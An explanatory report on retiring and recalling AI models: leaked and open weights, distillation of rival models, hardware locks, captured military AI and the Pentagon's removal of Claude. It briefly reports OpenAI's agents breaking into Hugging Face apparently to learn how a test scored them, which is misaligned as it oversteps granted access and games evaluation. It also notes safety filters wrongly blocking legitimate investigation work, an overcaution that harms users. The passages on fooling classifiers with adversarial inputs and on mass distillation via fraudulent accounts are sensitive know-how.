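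Moxie, a companion robot meant to help children with social and emotional skills, stopped working because its maker closed, although its users wanted to keep it. The robot depended on servers run by the company, Embodied. After Embodied announced in late 2024 that the service would end, some parents offered to pay much higher subscriptions and others suggested buying the company, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*.

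A group of former engineers wrote OpenMoxie, a program that runs on a home computer and replaces Embodied's servers. AppleInsider reported the plan in December 2024, with a warning that owners urgently needed to install an update on the robot itself. Embodied's servers shut down on 30 January 2025. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, OpenMoxie restored features such as reading activities, but only for robots that had received the update before the shutdown.

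The update was decisive because it let the robots connect to a different server. Embodied could have prevented that by withholding the update. A maker that wants its product to survive should send such an update months before the shutdown, since a robot that stays in storage for that whole period will miss it.

The revived robots also no longer have a company responsible for them. *OpenMoxie Release*, the notice sent to owners, says there is no customer support and directs them to a Reddit forum. Whoever runs the home server now influences what the robot tells a child. A maker planning a similar handover should have each device accept only a server that its user has paired with it, and should delete the children's stored conversations before the company closes.

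### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link was for BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. It has no central server to shut down, and the file stays available as long as a few people keep sharing it.

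The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they total about 236 GB, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in a little over five hours. The smallest model takes less than 20 minutes. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that someone used Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub to ask the company to add the torrent to the official instructions.

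Users also uploaded the weights to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests. In one request, quoted by Vice, Meta called the upload an "unauthorized distribution" that infringed its copyright. The largest known removal followed a notice dated 20 March, 17 days after the leak. GitHub applied that notice to the entire network of 403 repositories because Meta stated that all or most copies of the reported repository infringed to the same extent (GitHub, 2023).

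The notices made the weights harder to find on well-known sites but did not affect the torrent or the copies people already had. Sending them sooner would have helped only a little, because the files spread so quickly. The leak mattered less over time, mainly because Meta released later Llama models openly and LLaMA became outdated.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights in 2025 or 2026, though a thief has no reason to announce one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which stores both private and public models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how a test scored them, but an intruder with the same access might look for weights.

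An owner that discovers a leak should find out whether the leaked copy is the released model or a checkpoint from before safety training. It should send takedown notices the same day, replace any credentials in the leaked files, and warn people whose personal data someone could extract. If the owner had planned to destroy its own weights, it should first save what it needs to recognise models derived from the leaked one.

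### Why an open release cannot be reversed

When a developer deliberately publishes weights, strangers have copies from the first day, with permission to use them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts this with closed models, whose developers can in theory restrict or block access if people misuse them. The developer of an open model can't do that, or force users to install a safer version.

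Hosting sites can still remove the files they store. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones, who can look for copies stored or uploaded elsewhere. Requesting removal is therefore worthwhile when the danger comes from people who would not search for long.

Revoking the licence has even less effect on the files. Some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, can't be revoked for anyone who follows their terms. Others let the developer end the licence of a user who breaks the terms, and Meta's Llama licences then require that user to delete the model. A large company will probably comply because it has customers and can be sued, but an anonymous user can ignore the requirement and keep running the model. A developer can set stricter terms for its next version, but these don't change the terms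 for people who already have the previous one.

### How many copies outlive the original

Developers soon no longer need the original model because they can build on other people's versions of it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 models derived, over five generations, from a language model that IBM published on Hugging Face. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's model, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by compression. The other 128 were made from someone else's version, so their makers could have continued if IBM had deleted its own.

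Models with their safety training removed spread in the same way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had compressed and republished them in 8,164 repositories, an average of 2.4 per original, but one producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 compressed copies, more than nine each.

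10a Labs infer from these numbers that the models persist whatever happens to the originals. That is very likely, but they did not remove any originals and count what was left, and there seems to be no good measurement of how many copies survive a takedown. A rough calculation shows why complete removal is difficult. If a site finds and deletes each copy with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance of deleting all nine copies of a model is:

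0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

At least one copy would remain 61% of the time, without counting those on other sites or on people's own computers.

The same data give some reason to think that takedowns can help. Three accounts had published 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, so closing those accounts would remove about half the copies. One of the three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. Many models would then be harder to find in a convenient form, and convenience matters to developers. Of 1,643 applications built on such models, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

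A site can't remove a derived model it doesn't recognise. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but Bin Adil and Aamir point out that it is optional and nobody verifies it. A developer that may later want to recall an open model should record fingerprints of its weights before release, and search for descendants regularly while there are still few of them.

### Abilities that outlive the weights

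Distillation can preserve much of what a model does even if every copy of its weights is gone. A developer saves answers from the original model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar ones. For each answer, the training software minimises:

loss = −Σ log *p*(next token)

*p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher chose, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token that the student gives a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gives 90% adds only 0.1. This training needs only the teacher's text, so switching the teacher off prevents anyone from collecting more answers but leaves the saved ones useful.

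Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven companies, with totals for five:

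| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't show which company was most active on a typical day. In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba.

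A retired model's answers may be in the files of companies that never had an account with its developer, and the developer has no list of those companies. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and saved at least some of the answers. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had got them from services that resell access to Claude.

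Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI found more than 15,000 users sending prompts designed to reveal the model's hidden reasoning, with up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI believed that a core group was associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the users were connected. It confirmed that Moonshot had not broken into its systems. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so the requests on 24 and 25 July came too late to help train it, though the campaign had begun on 1 July.

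The US government supports the accusations. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing six named Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. It described distillation as common practice worldwide, including in the United States, and accused Washington of double standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

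The ministry also asserted that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. This claim has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. However, Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so using it did not require fraudulent accounts.

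Some independent researchers were sceptical too. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that they saw no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, and that some pointed to its technical innovations. The American companies have published much more since then. Their figures are good evidence that somebody collected answers on a very large scale, but weaker evidence of who did it, because outsiders can't inspect the logs. The figures also don't show how much of any rival model's ability came from those answers.

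Defences have to work while the model is still in service. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's early estimate that its new safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. One safeguard replaces the model's detailed reasoning with a summary, which is less useful for training. Before retiring the model, an owner can also require partners and resellers to delete their stored conversations, but this requirement has the same weakness as any other deletion clause.

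A student model may be more dangerous than its teacher. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the teacher's answers collected for training contain little about those subjects, while the teacher's safeguards don't carry over. If the student's developer then publishes its weights, they become as hard to recall as those of any other openly released model.

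### Locking weights to approved chips

Some researchers and companies want to build the off switch into the hardware. The owner would distribute weights only in encrypted form, and they would run only on chips that had current permission:

1. The chip sends an attestation report to the owner's licence server.
2. The server checks the report against a list of approved chips.
3. It sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open, with an expiry date.
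4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model.
5. When the permission expires, the chip erases the key and has to ask again.

To retire the model, the owner would stop issuing permissions. The encrypted files could stay where they were, as with cryptographic erase. The necessary parts already exist, since some AI chips can sign such reports and protect their memory from the rest of the computer.

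The main weakness is that every chip decrypts the same weights, so one failure anywhere releases them everywhere. Suppose 10,000 chips have permission, and each has a 0.01% chance per year of giving up the weights. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected chips they could handle and take apart, so the 0.01% figure may be optimistic for chips in private hands. An attacker could also exploit a fault in the approved software, steal the chip maker's or licence server's key, or bribe someone who has the unencrypted original. Distillation needs none of these attacks, because an authorised user can save the model's answers and train another model on them.

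Hardware locks are therefore most useful in partners' data centres, where there are few chips and a contract backs up the locks. They suit open release poorly, because people who download open weights want to inspect and change them, and locks can't be added to weights that are already public. They also let the owner of the licence server cut off every user at once. If that company fails, a hospital could lose a working system overnight, much as Moxie's users did, unless somebody has agreed in advance to take over the server or release the keys.

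### Delay before release, or a model nobody can take away

Nearly everyone in the debate over open-weight models agrees that publishing weights is irreversible, but they disagree about whether that is mainly a danger or a benefit.

Those who favour delay point out that a developer can still publish a model after waiting six months, but can't withdraw a published one if users discover a dangerous ability a month later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends considering staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and watches what people do at each step. One intermediate step is to give the weights only to selected researchers. Meta did this with LLaMA, and the weights leaked after a week. Staged release is more convincing when the early users reach the model through the developer's servers and never receive the weights.

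Supporters of open release see it as an advantage that no company or government can switch the model off. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

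Hugging Face's experience that month supports the letter's argument. When its staff investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged some of the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. Open weights also let a researcher repeat an old experiment, or a court rerun a disputed decision, even after a model is retired, without asking the developer for anything.

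This permanence depends on somebody keeping a copy. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 95 of the 52,227 repositories it examined became inaccessible during the study. That is only 0.2%, but an organisation that relied on one of them without saving a copy would have lost its model. Anyone who chooses an open model for its permanence should store a checked copy, with its software and licence.

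The case for delaying publication is strongest when a model has a dangerous ability that no downloadable model yet has. The case is weak if an equivalent is already public, because waiting keeps the model from users while protecting almost nobody. A developer should make this comparison for each dangerous ability and include versions with the safety training removed, since other people will make them. It should also decide before publication whether it could accept never being able to retire the model.

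## Retired, abandoned and captured military systems

Armed forces sell old equipment, leave it behind in a retreat and lose it in battle. A weapon that must work without a radio link carries its model on board, so whoever obtains the weapon may also get the weights. They can then study the weights in a laboratory for months, and contracts and takedown notices will not stop an enemy state.

### Documented losses

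In December 2022, it emerged that researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had bought six carelessly discarded US military biometric devices on eBay. US forces used such devices in Afghanistan and Iraq to record people's fingerprints, irises and faces and check them against watchlists. One device, which cost the researchers $68, contained the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people. Its last recorded use was near Kandahar in 2012. The storage was unencrypted, and anyone could get in with a documented default password.

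The New York Times reported that some of the 2,632 people were wanted terrorists, while others had worked with the US government or merely passed through a checkpoint. The Taliban, who have controlled Afghanistan since August 2021, could have used the device to identify people who had helped the Americans. The researchers recovered data from a device whose software still worked, but they did not report extracting a trained model.

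Iran captured a US stealth drone, the RQ-170 Sentinel, almost intact in December 2011 and later copied its design. Iran said it had taken control of the drone electronically, while US officials blamed a malfunction. Iran displayed a copy in May 2014 and went on to build smaller versions. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace, and Israeli officers said its design came from the RQ-170. In 2013 Iranian television broadcast video that it said came from the captured drone's memory. If so, Iran had read some of the stored data, but no independent source has confirmed that it recovered the flight software, which engineers would not have needed to copy the aircraft's shape.

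More recent captures include computers built to run AI. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, described the parts of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can find and select targets by itself. Its main computer contained a Jetson Orin, a module that the US company Nvidia sells for running AI models in robots. The same month, a Ukrainian general reported finding this kind of module in a version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. In January 2026 HUR listed a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap general-purpose computer, among the parts of Russia's new Geran-5 drone. HUR called that part a tracker, so this doesn't show that the Geran-5 uses AI.

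| Loss | What the finder obtained | Software or model recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric devices, 2022 | Records of 2,632 people | Working software and data, but no reported model |
| RQ-170, 2011 | An almost intact aircraft | Iran claimed to have read stored data, without independent confirmation |
| V2U and Shahed drones, 2025 | Modules that can run AI models | Hardware only, in the public accounts |
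| Geran-5, 2026 | A small computer | Hardware only, in the public accounts |

The public accounts from Ukraine probably understate what its specialists learned. An agency that had extracted a working model from an enemy drone would have good reason to keep quiet, because the enemy might replace the model if it found out.

### What a captured model could reveal

A retired targeting model may reveal which features its successor uses to identify targets. This inference from laboratory research is fairly strong, but there appears to be no public case of an army using a captured model to defeat its replacement.

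The simplest image classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Someone who has the weights knows which way to change each pixel to lower the score. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.02 in the right direction lowers the score by:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

Someone without the weights can only guess the direction of each change, so most of the changes cancel out. The score then typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02, a hundredth as far as an attacker with the weights could move it.

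If the successor's weights have the same sign as the old ones for only 60% of the pixels, the pattern designed against the old model still lowers the new model's score by 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4, twenty times the effect of guessing. Real models are far more complicated, but researchers have known since 2013 that images designed to fool one neural network often fool others trained for the same task. The attack can also work on real objects. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier misread it in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car, though they had access to the model they were attacking.

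Even without this mathematics, an opponent could photograph its own vehicles under different camouflage nets, at different distances and in different weather, run the captured model on the pictures, and see which vehicles the model misses. An armed force should therefore protect a retired model for as long as any model derived from it or trained on the same images remains in service.

### Demilitarising surplus equipment

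Under US rules, *demilitarisation* means removing the military capability of equipment before it leaves the Defense Department's control. The department's manual gives every item a code. Workers can sell some items as they are, must remove or destroy the key parts of others, and must completely destroy the most sensitive.

The codes describe physical objects, so they are poorly suited to AI. Anyone can buy a Jetson Orin, so there is little reason to crush the hardware, but the weights stored on it may be the most sensitive thing in the vehicle. The disposal file for equipment with a model on board should therefore contain both the code and a sanitisation certificate for every storage device. Paperwork alone isn't enough, though. The US agency that handles surplus said that troops should have destroyed the biometric devices on site, but at least six reached eBay.

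Controls on buyers can fail too. In 2017 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a law enforcement agency, applied for surplus military equipment in its name, and received more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles.

Retreating troops have no time to follow a disposal manual. Before US forces left Kabul airport in August 2021, they disabled 73 aircraft and dozens of armoured vehicles. About $7 billion worth of equipment that the United States had given to Afghan forces also stayed in the country, and the departing troops could not reach most of it. A state that supplies allies with AI weapons could use expiring licences, so that captured weapons stop working when their licences run out. Its allies may refuse, since the supplier could disable their weapons during a war by not renewing the licences.

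### Erasing keys on command or on tampering

Equipment that may be captured needs a quick way to zeroise the key that decrypts its model weights. The crew can press a button, a commander can send a signal, or sensors can trigger the erasure when someone opens the case.

Crews without such a method have to improvise. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew attacked secret equipment with an axe and poured coffee into it, but some of the material survived. A US review found that the crew lacked proper training in emergency destruction.

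*Anti-tamper design* aims to make a captured device hard to study even if nobody sends an order to erase it. Designers can surround the chips with a mesh of fine wires that triggers erasure if someone drills through it. They can also keep the encryption key only in memory that needs power, so that a drone loses the key if a crash disconnects its battery. The battery may stay connected in a crash, so the drone should also erase the key when it detects an impact.

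Erasure has to be extremely reliable, because an opponent needs only one readable copy. Suppose an army loses 30 drones that all carry the same model, and the erasure works 95% of the time. The chance that at least one drone still has its key is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

To keep that chance below 10%, erasure has to work more than 99.6% of the time. An army that uses thousands of drones should therefore expect to lose a model eventually. It can limit the damage by loading each drone with a small model that recognises only the targets for its mission.

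More sensitive tamper sensors are also more likely to trigger an erasure by mistake. Suppose an army has 2,000 vehicles with these sensors, and rough roads, flat backup batteries or careless mechanics set off 1% of them each year, causing 20 false erasures. If the enemy captures four vehicles in the same year and their systems are erased too, five out of six erasures are false alarms. A false alarm during a battle could leave a crew without the system that warns them of incoming fire.

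Requiring two sensors to trigger removes most false alarms but misses more real attacks. If each sensor detects 95% of attempts to open the case, both will trigger in only about 90% of them. A better solution is to make false alarms easy to recover from: the sensors should erase only the key, which the crew's headquarters can reload in minutes, and leave the encrypted weights in place.

An enemy can also cause false alarms deliberately. If a weapon erases its key after 24 hours without contact, an enemy can disarm it by jamming its radio for that long. The time limit has to be longer than any loss of contact the unit might reasonably face.

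Some users do more than erase their systems. In April 2025 Forbes reported a Russian complaint that captured Ukrainian drones contained malware that damaged the USB port or revealed the location of anyone who reused them. An explosive charge that destroys the computer is riskier. It may count as a booby-trap, which international law restricts, if its designers intend it to injure whoever picks up the device.

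### How mines have to stop working

The most precise international rules for making weapons stop working automatically concern mines and are in Amended Protocol II, a 1996 addition to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its strict limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to those that troops place by hand outside marked and guarded areas. A separate treaty, the Ottawa Convention, bans its members from using any anti-personnel mines.

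Each mine needs two features. A *self-destruct* mechanism blows it up after a set time. A back-up *self-deactivation* feature makes it unable to function because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently. For 10,000 activated mines, the limits are:

| Time after placement | Limit | Out of 10,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | At most 10% have failed to self-destruct | At most 1,000 remain |
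| 120 days | At most 1 in 1,000 still work as mines | At most 10 still work |

If 1,000 mines survive the first stage, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them. The disabled mines still contain explosives, and the people who clear the area can't tell them from the live ones.

Under the rule of thumb used for checking erased disks, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a design meets the second limit of fewer than 1 in 1,000 mines still working. Testing the two features separately would take only about 330 tests, 30 for the 10% limit and 300 for the 1% that the back-up may miss, but this assumes that the features fail independently. If 0.5% of the mines have a manufacturing fault that defeats both features, 50 out of 10,000 will still work, which is five times the limit.

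### How far the limits suit autonomous weapons

Software makes the independence assumption much weaker. If 10,000 autonomous weapons each have a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of remaining active after their deadline, about ten will do so, and very rarely more than twenty. If instead they all run the same program, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its timer has a bug, the average is still ten, but either none of them remains active or all 10,000 do. A limit expressed as a percentage doesn't distinguish between these two designs, even though they aren't equally safe.

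The battery requirement carries over better. A drone that circles while it looks for a target can't attack once it runs out of power, whatever its software does. A ground robot with a solar panel has no such limit, so its designer would have to add a component that fails permanently, such as a fuse that blows when the mission ends.

It is also harder to define when an autonomous weapon's use ends. A mine's time limit runs from when someone places it. An autonomous weapon might have to stop when it loses contact, when it leaves its assigned area or when a ceasefire begins, and it can't respond to a ceasefire unless it receives a signal. A short default time limit that a commander has to renew would cover all three situations.

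Although an exhausted battery makes a mine useless, a robot's model remains intact after its battery runs out. An enemy can collect the robot, connect a new battery and read the storage. The event that disables the weapon should therefore also destroy the key that decrypts its model weights.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the same convention, have not produced comparable numerical limits. In 2023 the United States, Britain and several allies proposed draft articles that list self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms among the possible safeguards. The group's negotiating text of May 2025 would have states limit the targets, duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate or a deadline in days, so a manufacturer could meet either with a timer it had hardly tested.

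### Military policy on retirement

National policies cover the use of autonomous weapons in far more detail than their retirement. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. It also requires anti-tamper mechanisms and measures to prevent unauthorised people from taking control. These rules help if the enemy captures a weapon, but the directive has no procedure for retiring a system or deciding what happens to its weights.

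In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published Britain's equivalent for military AI in general, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It applies throughout a system's life and makes senior officers responsible for the use of AI in their organisations, so there should be someone to ask about a retired model. Most of its rules cover development and use rather than disposal.

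A UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 lists decommissioning as the last stage of an AI system's life cycle, but it covers only non-military AI. A resolution on military AI that December affirmed that international law applies at every stage of the life cycle. Together they support the view that a state remains responsible for a military AI system while it disposes of it. However, General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and neither resolution explains how to retire a system safely.

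### The order to remove Claude

The best-documented attempt to remove a commercial model from military systems began in the United States in February 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the model, Anthropic's Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

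The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and gave the military six months to stop using Claude.

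Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set out the terms in a memo dated 6 March:

- Commanders had to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days.
- Contractors had to stop using them in defence work by the same deadline.
- Only Davies could grant an exemption, for a critical activity with no viable alternative, and the applicant had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

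Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that commanders were to begin the ramp-down with systems for critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify that they had complied.

Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months. Anthropic cited this requirement against him in *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), arguing that nobody would rely on a real saboteur for half a year. The requirement was still a sensible decommissioning step, because the military was about to go to war with Iran and had no replacement on its classified networks.

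### Why removal took seven months

Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, but the March memo's 180 days moved the deadline to 2 September. A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk.

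Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force issued its own instructions, less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days after the second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors on 9 July, 98 days after the memo, although some had apparently heard earlier. The laboratory asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. A contractor that first learned of the order from this notice had 23 days to search its systems and another month to replace whatever it found.

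Searching was difficult because software companies build on one another's products. A contractor may buy a document-summarising program without knowing that it sends the documents to Claude. Breaking Defense pointed out that even taking an inventory could be complex. A bill of materials that named the model inside each product would have resolved most of these questions in advance.

Hegseth first announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic at all, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to defence contracts. A contractor could therefore keep using Claude for civilian customers but had to keep it out of military projects, which is harder to check than a complete removal. Removing Claude also doesn't remove the work it helped produce, such as code, which keeps working after a programmer closes the account. The California court noted that contractors supplied products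 made with the help of Anthropic's technology to varying degrees.

Claude was hardest to remove from Maven Smart System, a platform run by Palantir that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that analysts fed satellite images, drone footage and other data from Maven into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former defence official, said the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

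Removal took longer than the minimum estimated before the order. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* cited a report that it would take at least three months. Operators would have to change how they fed data to the models, find new ways to share it with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements worked as the military expected. The Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products on 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's first announcement.

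Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, quite apart from the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon now uses models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Any organisation can remove a model much faster if it has already tested and installed a second one.

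### A supplier without an off switch

The dispute also produced unusually clear evidence about what a supplier can do to a model on a customer's closed network. Michael originally justified the designation by claiming that Anthropic might disable or secretly alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that once Claude is running on the military's systems, the company can't change it, turn it off or see how people use it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarised this as the absence of a "kill switch".

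The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but the company can't read the scores, and the monitoring software can't block anything. Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons were purely contractual, so the military could have broken them without the company knowing.

The lack of an off switch protects the military from losing a system during an operation, but it also means that the supplier can't decommission the system or confirm that the customer has. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. That help could include advice and documents, but whoever ran each platform had to do the deletion.

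### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August the California court ruled that one designation was unlawful. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no reason to think the company would sabotage its models. The court also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

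ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic's intentions didn't matter, even if they were noble. The company builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its potential to send out updates. Anthropic had argued that the government tests every version before using it, which would make a hidden change harder to introduce, though testing can't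 rule one out.

The removal could continue because the Pentagon needed only one valid designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

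Civilian agencies, unlike the Pentagon, have been adopting Claude. On 27 October Anthropic announced a new agreement offering Claude at a discount to all three branches of the federal government and to state and local governments. According to Anthropic, around 500 US government organisations use Claude (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*). A contractor that works for both the Pentagon and a civilian agency may therefore have to ban Claude from its Pentagon project while the civilian agency pays for Claude on another.

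### Whether Claude is gone

Officials and others familiar with the work have given conflicting accounts of the removal. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and some said it was used through Maven.

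The accounts may be compatible if Michael meant that Maven's main functions had moved while some users still had access to Claude. Otherwise, either Michael or the BBC's sources were wrong. Maven's request logs could settle the question, but the Pentagon has not published them. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* includes the same department statement, so it isn't independent confirmation.

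Michael later gave a narrower description. Asked on television on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and added that it was not using Claude for its supply chain or for anything Anthropic refuses to do. His answer, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), does not rule out other uses, such as cyber defence. In May, Michael had described Anthropic's Mythos model, which is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, as a separate national security matter for the whole government. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff had used Mythos models throughout the dispute.

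All these statements are about use. The reported terms of the order require removal and a certificate of compliance, but they don't specify how to erase weights, destroy keys or check backups. A copy of Claude Gov could remain on a partner's classified server without contradicting the Pentagon's October statement, and Anthropic couldn't see it.
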